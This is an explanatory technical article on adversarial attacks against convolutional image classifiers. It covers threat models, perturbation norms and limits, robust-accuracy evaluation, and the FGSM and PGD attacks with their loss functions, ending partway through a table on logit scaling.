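# Testing convolutional image classifiers with adversarial attacks, and using the results to design defences

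## What an adversarial attack measures

An adversarial attack alters an image, usually very slightly, to make an image classifier assign it to the wrong class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They use these attacks to measure how easily a network can be fooled, and use the results to train networks that are harder to fool. Much of this research concerns convolutional neural networks, for years the standard design for recognising objects in images.

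### From pixels to a predicted class

A convolutional image classifier takes a list of numbers as input, usually between 0 and 1, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour one. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and the layer then sets negative results to zero. Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones, so their results depend on larger and larger parts of the picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ran some of the first attacks on AlexNet, a 2012 network, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. The last layer produces 1,000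 numbers, one for each class of object.

These raw scores are called logits. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function can turn logits into probabilities without changing their order.

Most attacks also need a gradient. During training, a program calculates how the network's error would change if each internal weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same kind of calculation to find how fast a chosen output rises or falls as each pixel value changes. These rates make up the gradient with respect to the input. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues) describes the full table of these rates, the Jacobian, as the influence of each input value on each class.

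A hypothetical example shows why such rates matter. Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's, and moving any one of 3,000 pixel values by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction reduces that lead by 0.001. Each change alone has a negligible effect, but all 3,000 together reduce the lead by about 3 and flip the prediction, although no value has moved by more than a hundredth of its range.

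### Two discoveries in 2013

People were deliberately evading classifiers before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of such evasion to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. People who worked on such filters also criticized ordinary testing, which counts errors on a held-back part of the collected data. That count predicts later performance only if later data resemble the collected data, and an attacker will deliberately make them differ. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) therefore proposed a "what-if" analysis, in which the designer simulates attacks before deployment and measures the damage.

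In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack classifiers that computed a score g(x), positive for a malicious input and negative for a legitimate one. The attack searched for the input x with the lowest score within a distance d_max of the original. It took small steps down the gradient, and whenever a step left the permitted region, it moved the input back to the region's edge.

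In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack altered an image of a "3" until the classifier labelled it "7", though the result looked little like a 7. In the main experiment, on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues raised d_max, the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0 to 50 and measured how the share of missed malware grew. Five to ten added keywords were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.

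According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues came to adversarial attacks by trying to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its predicted class, and expected to see the background or the object's shape change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. They altered photographs so that AlexNet classified them as ostriches, although they looked the same as the originals to a human viewer.

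They also compared these changes with random noise, using small non-convolutional networks and the digit images. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, on the 0-to-1 scale, brought two of the networks to 100% error. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either. The errors therefore lie in particular directions that random sampling hardly ever hits, but that an attack searches for directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general difficulty of random testing: if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

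### The threat model

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they want to achieve, and which changes they may make. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no restrictions could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

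Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights and any built-in defence, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, perhaps just the winning label, or develops the attack on a substitute network. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

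NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and most real attackers have limited access, but researchers test mainly in the white-box setting. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a network that withstands all white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but not vice versa. Secrecy is also weak protection. In the PDF experiments, attackers who built a substitute classifier from only 100 files did nearly as well as attackers with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one network and enlarged the changes to 0.1. A second network, trained on entirely different images, misclassified 43% of these digits, compared with under 3% when the changes were random noise of the same size. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how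 it works.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce the particular wrong class the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these conditions as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*, where y is the true class and y* is the attacker's chosen class. The untargeted goal is easier in principle, but Carlini and colleagues point out that even when any wrong class will do, targeting each one in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because many untargeted algorithms lower the correct class's score while targeted ones raise another class's score. Biggio and Roli write "error-specific" for what most of the literature calls targeted, and use "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs.

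*Permitted change.* The change δ to an image is the list of differences between the altered and the original values. Its size usually may not exceed a perturbation limit ε. That size depends on the norm used to measure it, and four norms are common. The table shows the size of two changes to a four-value image under each norm.

| Norm | What it measures | Change (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | Change (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
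|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of altered values | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √0.04 = 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 allows the change on the right but not the one on the left, and an ℓ0 limit of 2 does the opposite. On real images, attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits tend to alter all pixels slightly, producing an effect that Biggio and Roli compare to an indistinguishable blur. Attacks under an ℓ1 limit alter a few pixels strongly, like grains of salt and pepper.

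None of these norms measures what a person would notice, and Sheatsley and colleagues report a continuing dispute over whether they are useful at all. A real attacker might rotate the picture or change its colours, which would exceed any small limit without confusing a human viewer. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norms as a minimum standard, because a network that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. Their argument supports trusting a low score much more than a high one, since a high score under one norm is little evidence of how the network handles changes outside the limit.

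### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Ideal robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of test images x for which the network outputs the correct class for x + δ under every permitted change δ. A change is permitted if its norm is at most ε and it keeps the pixel values in their valid range. Because δ = 0 is permitted, ideal robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

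Clean accuracy and robust accuracy should be reported together. No attack can change the output of a network that labels every input "cat", but on a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a defence that greatly reduces clean accuracy may be useless where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm.

Computing the ideal figure means checking whether any permitted change to each image makes the network misclassify it, and there are far too many changes to try them all. If each of the 784 values in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can move by up to 8 of the 256 grey levels in either direction, there are up to 17^784 candidate images, a number with 965 digits. Some methods are faster than trying every candidate, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the exact calculation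 is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. Testers therefore run attacks and report robust accuracy as the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after those attacks.

### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

An adversarial attack can overestimate a classifier's robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, because it produces an altered version that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and confirming that the network misclassifies it. A failed attack shows only that one search found no error, and another permitted change might still cause one. The measured robust accuracy therefore counts every image that is truly robust and possibly some that are not, which makes it an upper limit on the true value. A lower limit requires a proof that covers all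 permitted changes.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same argument in terms of loss, a numerical measure of error. The true adversarial risk L is the average, over images, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. A particular attack f yields a measured risk L̂(f), which cannot exceed L. They call the difference L − L̂(f) the network's obscurity to that attack. In ordinary testing, the average loss on fresh images is an unbiased estimate of the true average, and more images make it more precise. In adversarial testing, only a better attack can close the gap between L and L̂(f), however many images are used.

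Robust accuracy can be much lower under a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues re-examined a defence that cleaned up images before classifying them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its robust accuracy was 75% under the original type of test and 0% under their stronger attack.

In an earlier case, from 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a PDF malware detector with a nonlinear decision rule and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. Biggio and Roli observe that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

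In Biggio and colleagues' first measurements with their gradient attack, neural networks misleadingly looked much more robust than the other PDF classifiers. The networks' score was almost flat over wide regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, many more attacks succeeded against the same networks with the same permitted changes.

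### Several attacks, counted image by image

Since any one attack can miss errors, testers use several. Sheatsley and colleagues assembled 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and found that their relative strength depended heavily on the dataset, the threat model and how the network was trained. Nobody can pick the best attack in advance, and an attack that is weak on average may still cause errors on images where a stronger one fails.

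In an example test set of ten images, the network classifies nine correctly before any attack and gets image 10 wrong, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1, 2 and 3, and attack B makes it misclassify images 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Images | Unaltered | After attack A | After attack B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong | correct | lost |
| 2, 3 | correct | wrong | wrong | lost |
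| 4, 5 | correct | correct | wrong | lost |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | correct | correct | correct | survive |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | lost |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The robust accuracy is 40%. Averaging the two attacks would give 55%, and reporting only the stronger one would give 50%. Both figures are too high because, by definition, an image counts as robust only if no permitted change causes an error, and attack A found an error-causing change for image 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over images. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to a large pool of attacks, keeping the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image.

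RobustBench also saves computation by running each attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones. In this example, attack B would skip images 1, 2 and 3 and break only 4 and 5, and the result would still be 40%. Adding a third attack could lower that figure but not raise it. All the attacks must use the same threat model, because an error found under a looser limit or in a different norm does not count as an error under this one.

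Some papers instead report an attack success rate, and its denominator needs checking because it may include only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Attacks A and B together break five of the nine such images, a success rate of 56%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 44%, the share of those nine that survive, whereas robust accuracy is 40% because it counts all ten images.

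## Test datasets and perturbation limits

Robust accuracy depends on the test images and the perturbation limit as well as the network. Most published figures come from tests on four public image datasets with a few common limits.

### The datasets

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 |
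| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects, animals and plants, 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | photographs, usually resized to 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Small networks do well on MNIST, so it is useful for quick trials of a new attack and for methods that are too slow for large networks. CIFAR-10 is the most common choice for comparing defences, because its images are varied but small enough to attack thousands of times. CIFAR-100 has the same image size but a tenth as many training images per class. With the same training method, network design and perturbation limit, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100.

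ImageNet images are the closest to the photographs that a deployed system would handle, but attacking them takes the most computation. Croce and colleagues judged it infeasible to run strong attacks on all 50,000 images, so they drew 5,000 at random and published the list for others to use.

Some papers also use SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, or the German traffic-sign collection, which has 43 classes and appeals to researchers interested in driving.

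### The usual limits

These are the most common limits, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | no common value |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

Image files usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels. A pixel with red, green and blue values of (120, 64, 200) can become anything from (112, 56, 192) to (128, 72, 208), and the attacker can change all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR image independently. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times as large, at about 76 levels.

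The limits used for a single dataset allow changes of different sizes under different norms. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit. The ℓ1 limit of 12 allows an attacker to turn four black pixels white, or to move every value by about one level. A network's scores under two norms therefore do not show which kind of change it handles better.

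Many of these limits are customary. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wrote that the permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity, but they did not derive the two numbers from any measurement of it. They also published their networks and invited others to attack them, and researchers came to test new attacks on these networks routinely. The ℓ1 limit of 12 on CIFAR-10 goes back at least to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), in which Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter also used limits of 2.0 and 10 on MNIST.

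Croce and colleagues took RobustBench's perturbation limits from earlier papers, reasoning that changes within those limits should not alter an image's true class. Scionis and colleagues call the choice of any single limit arbitrary. On ImageNet, they use limits of 3.0 for the ℓ2 norm and 40 for the ℓ1 norm, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses 2 and 75.

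An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.7 after testing with too weak an attack.

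### Why MNIST stopped being informative

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks on adversarial examples. Under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation limit was far larger for MNIST.

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, so rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes the attack. Training produced a similar form of thresholding in the robust network, which used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes max(0, αx − β) from one pixel value x, where α and β are constants. Its output is zero for every pixel darker than a cut-off, and stays zero unless the attacker can raise the pixel above it.

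Rounding pixels to black and white only partly explains how some networks resist attacks on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues built this rounding into networks by hand, without training on adversarial examples, a simple attack fooled the networks on every test image. But rounding would destroy most of the information in a colour photograph, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a defence will work on other images.

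Accuracy on MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3 is weak evidence of robustness in other norms. A network can resist ℓ∞ attacks by thresholding pixels, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit lets an attacker push a few pixels across the threshold. Maini and colleagues trained a network against ℓ∞ attacks, and it kept 90.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3, 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks at 2.0, and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks at 10. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), argue that MNIST is still worth keeping because thresholding becomes a handicap when a network has to resist several norms. That is a good reason to test several norms on MNIST, but it does not make the ℓ∞ score at 0.3 more informative.

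### Resolution and preprocessing on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs vary in size, so a program resizes and crops them before classification. In RobustBench, each network's designers choose the resolution, and the same ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 applies at every size.

A larger version of an image gives the network more detail but also gives the attacker more pixel values to change. Singh and colleagues measured this trade-off on a large convolutional network trained at 224 × 224, without retraining it for other sizes.

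| Test resolution | Unaltered | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

Increasing the input size from 224 to 256 pixels raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points at a perturbation limit of 4/255, without changing the network's weights. At a limit of 8/255, once the input size had reached 320 pixels, the extra freedom for the attacker outweighed the benefit of the extra detail.

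Comparing image resolutions is harder under ℓ2, because a fixed limit spread over more pixels allows less change to each. To keep the allowed change per pixel constant, the limit must rise in proportion to the image's width, from 3.0 at 224 pixels to about 3.4 at 256. When Singh and colleagues scaled the limit this way, the gain from higher resolution nearly disappeared.

The software used to resize images can affect the results. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of the same libraries changed a network's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of the 5,000 images, and they now specify which versions to use.

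Another common step is to standardise the values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.23 for ImageNet. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) explains that the perturbation limit applies to the raw values, so it needs converting for an attack that works on standardised ones. Without the conversion, a limit of 4/255 would allow a change of less than one brightness level, and the network would look much more robust than it is.

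### Comparing figures from different papers

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if their perturbation limits match, and small mismatches are common. RobustBench marks seven entries on its CIFAR-10 list and three on its CIFAR-100 list as using 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The robust accuracy of the ImageNet network in the table above fell by six to seven points for each additional 1/255 between 4/255 and 8/255. At that rate, using 7.9/255 instead of 8/255 would raise robust accuracy by about 0.6 points. The rate on CIFAR-10 may differ, but many neighbouring entries on that list are less than 0.6 points apart.

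Published limits can also be wrong. In *Mind the box* (2021), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had reported 55.0% accuracy under attack with an ℓ1 limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The designers told them that the correct limit was 12. In Croce and Hein's own tests, the network scored 60.6% at a limit of 8 and 51.9% at 12. The wrong limit therefore made the original attack look stronger than theirs, when it was weaker.

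### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a network might be given, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 70%, this is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.46 for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 70% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true robust accuracy of roughly 67% to 73%.

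The attack's random choices affect the results much less. Croce and colleagues repeated the RobustBench evaluation of four networks with four sets of random choices, and the results had a standard deviation of at most 0.018 points.

Testers can compare two networks more precisely if they attack both on the same images. In an invented example, network A has a robust accuracy of 70% and network B has 68% on the same 1,000 images.

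| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A survives** | 660 | 40 |
| **A fails** | 20 | 280 |

If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be 2.1 points, and A's lead could easily be luck. When both networks are tested on the same 1,000 images, the difference depends only on the 60 images that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't. A alone is correct on 40 of these and B alone on 20, so the standard error is √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/1,000)/1,000, or 0.77 points, and A's lead is 2.6 standard errors. This calculation needs both networks' results for every image, which is a good reason to publish those results along with the final percentages.

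### Norms and visibility

Two perturbations of the same size under a norm can look very different. The same ℓ1 limit allows both conspicuous changes to a few pixels and faint changes across much of the image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 limit fixed and also capped the change to each value in the image. On one ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate only from 89% to 85%.

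ℓ∞ limits have a similar problem. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports distortion in LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. The average was 0.09 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the same limit produced very different amounts of distortion from one image to the next.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares how noticeable two kinds of image change are. Changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value scored 0.067 on average, while trimming two pixels from the picture and resizing it scored 0.074, so the two are about equally noticeable by that measure. But the trim moves sharp edges, which changes some pixel values by far more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ test with that limit would exclude it.

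The usual perturbation limits do not mark a sharp boundary between changes people can see and changes they can't. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a study in which 26 volunteers compared face photographs side by side with altered copies. They did no better than chance at a limit of 4/255, but answered correctly 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

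Some researchers adjust the limit to the type of image. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 on most datasets but 3/255 on greyscale tissue images, so that the changes stay invisible and don't alter the true class. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that six US election-security experts looked at examples of printed ballots and voted on what was imperceptible. They settled on 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR limit.

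Norms can still serve as the minimum standard that Carlini and colleagues defend. They are easy to apply because a tester can subtract the original image from the altered one to check whether an attack stayed within the limit, without a panel of viewers or a second neural network that might itself be wrong. But the standard makes sense only while the limit is small enough to preserve the image's true class. Mądry and colleagues show MNIST digits with ℓ2 changes of up to 4 that could also mislead a person, so a network's error on such an image is hardly a fault.

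### Random corruptions

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C by applying ordinary kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, rather than changes chosen by an attacker. The standard test uses 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, and many of the changes are plainly visible.

Every network is tested on the same corrupted files, whereas an adversarial test normally creates new images for each network. Corruption accuracy is an average over all kinds and severities of corruption, so an image that a network classifies correctly in 74 of its 75 versions earns almost full credit. Under the worst-case rule for robust accuracy, the one failure would make the image count as wrong.

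Croce and colleagues found that networks trained against adversarial attacks, particularly ℓ2 attacks, tended to do better than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10-C, which measures accuracy on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise. But a high corruption score cannot replace an adversarial test, and neither can a test with random noise.

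## Gradient attacks within a fixed perturbation limit

Most published robust accuracies come from attacks that use the network's gradient to search for a misclassified image within a fixed perturbation limit. The main attacks differ in how they move through the permitted region and in the quantity they are designed to increase.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum w·x of the input values. A change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker increases the score most by setting δ = ε sign(w), which raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. With n input values and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn.

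A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the limit is 8/255, each value contributes 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, and together they shift the score by 0.96. If the values move just as far but in random directions, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017.

The aligned change is 55 times as effective as the random one, although both have the same size under all four norms. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. This scaling helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise caused so few errors.

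A neural network is not linear, but near a given image x a linear function approximates its loss L:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x)

∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The earlier argument gives δ = ε sign(∇L(x)), which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Under an ℓ2 limit, the change that most increases the linear approximation of the loss is the gradient scaled to length ε.

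On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25, FGSM made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried it on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst permitted change, and here it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on piecewise-linear networks by finding where the network's output bends along a straight line through the input. There were more bends in the direction used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) than in random directions, and the original image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces. FGSM can still succeed on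 such a network, but the gradient at the original image is an unreliable guide to the loss further along the line.

### Many steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

An attacker can correct for these bends by taking a small step, computing a new gradient and stepping again. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this the basic iterative method. They moved each pixel value by one brightness level per step, and after each step they clipped any value that was more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255. They took 10 steps for a limit of 8 levels and 20 steps for a limit of 16.

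They compared the two methods on Inception v3, a convolutional network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limits, but accuracy then stayed about the same until the limit reached 32/255. The iterative method was more effective at limits below 48/255. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full limit, so a larger limit means a larger change based on the same gradient.

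Mądry and colleagues used a version that starts from a random point, and called it projected gradient descent (PGD). Sheatsley and colleagues treat the random start as the only difference between PGD and the basic iterative method. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each value of the image, and keep the result between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
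3. Move each value by a fixed step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result onto the permitted set: return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the end of that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the network still classifies the image correctly, restart from another random point, up to a set number of times.

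Steps 2 to 4 amount to x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(∇L(x_t))), where Π stands for the projection.

Suppose a pixel value is 250 on a 0 to 255 scale, and the limit is 8. The attack can move it anywhere from 242 to 255, because 256 to 258 are not valid values. If the random start is 247, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 249, 251, 253 and 255. The next step takes it to 257, and the projection returns it to 255. Under an ℓ2 limit, the projection instead scales every pixel's change by the same factor whenever the length of the total change exceeds ε, which brings that length back to ε.

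### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The steps must be long enough, or there must be enough of them, to cross the permitted region. Each value has a range of up to 2ε, so crossing it from end to end takes up to 2ε/α steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels for one test, which cover 14 of the 16 levels, and 20 such steps for a stronger one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 and three restarts, so each run can cross the region in eight steps and use the other 12 to refine the result. Steps that are too long can jump back and forth over a good point, and with very short steps the run may stay near its starting point.

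Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks, and a run usually climbs the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues measured the effects of steps and restarts on their MNIST network at a limit of 0.3.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

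On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

The error can be much larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on FGSM examples with a large limit, the networks learned to recognise that narrow set of changes and were not robust to PGD. A high FGSM score is therefore almost useless as evidence of robustness.

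Running PGD from more random starts soon brings little gain. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on individual images, and for each image the final losses were close together, with no outliers, even though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses, and described PGD as a "universal" attack of this type. But the loss they measured was cross-entropy, and later attacks that increased a different quantity found errors that PGD had missed.

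### Three loss functions

An attack succeeds when some wrong class has the largest logit. That condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker maximizes a smooth substitute instead. In the formulas below, y is the true class, z_i is the logit of class i, p_i is its softmax probability, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

| Loss | Formula |
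|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j) |
| Carlini–Wagner margin | max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) |

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy. Raising it lowers the probability of the true class, but the lost probability can go to any of the other classes. The margin loss compares the true class directly with the highest-scoring other class. Its advantage, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets out formally, is that it is negative for every correct prediction and zero or positive for every error (counting ties as errors).

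No single cross-entropy value separates correct classifications from incorrect ones. With ten classes, a network can be correct when the true class has barely more than 10% of the probability, a loss of almost 2.30, and wrong when the true class has just under 50%, a loss of about 0.69. Between these values, the loss alone is not enough to tell whether the attack has succeeded.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of the same image, both within 8/255 of the original. The margin and DLR values below follow from the logits listed there.

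| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.2% | 57.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| DLR loss | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| Result | still correct | misclassified |

An attack guided by cross-entropy would select version A because the true class has a lower probability there. However, the remaining probability is spread over nine wrong classes, and none of them is more probable than the true class. In version B, a single wrong class gains most of the probability.

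To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues attacked a robustly trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with PGD and with an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. PGD failed on 190 images where the other attack succeeded, even though PGD's altered versions of those images had higher cross-entropy on average.

Changing the loss doesn't make PGD redundant, though. On a larger network, a ResNet-34, PGD broke 56.55% of the images in the dataset and the Carlini–Wagner attack broke 56.28%, but together they broke 58.12%. PGD broke 1.84% of the dataset that the Carlini–Wagner attack missed, and the Carlini–Wagner attack broke 1.57% that PGD missed.

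### How large logits remove the gradient

Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which comes from computer arithmetic. Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

When the network is almost certain of the true class, 1 − p_y and the probabilities of all the other classes are close to zero, so every term of the gradient is too. A network's designers can cause this, deliberately or not, by multiplying all the logits by the same large positive number. This doesn't change any predictions, because the logits stay in the same order.

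Take a network with three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the first of which belongs to the true class.

| Logits | Probability of the second class | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.11 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.67 |
| 400, 200, 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.67 |

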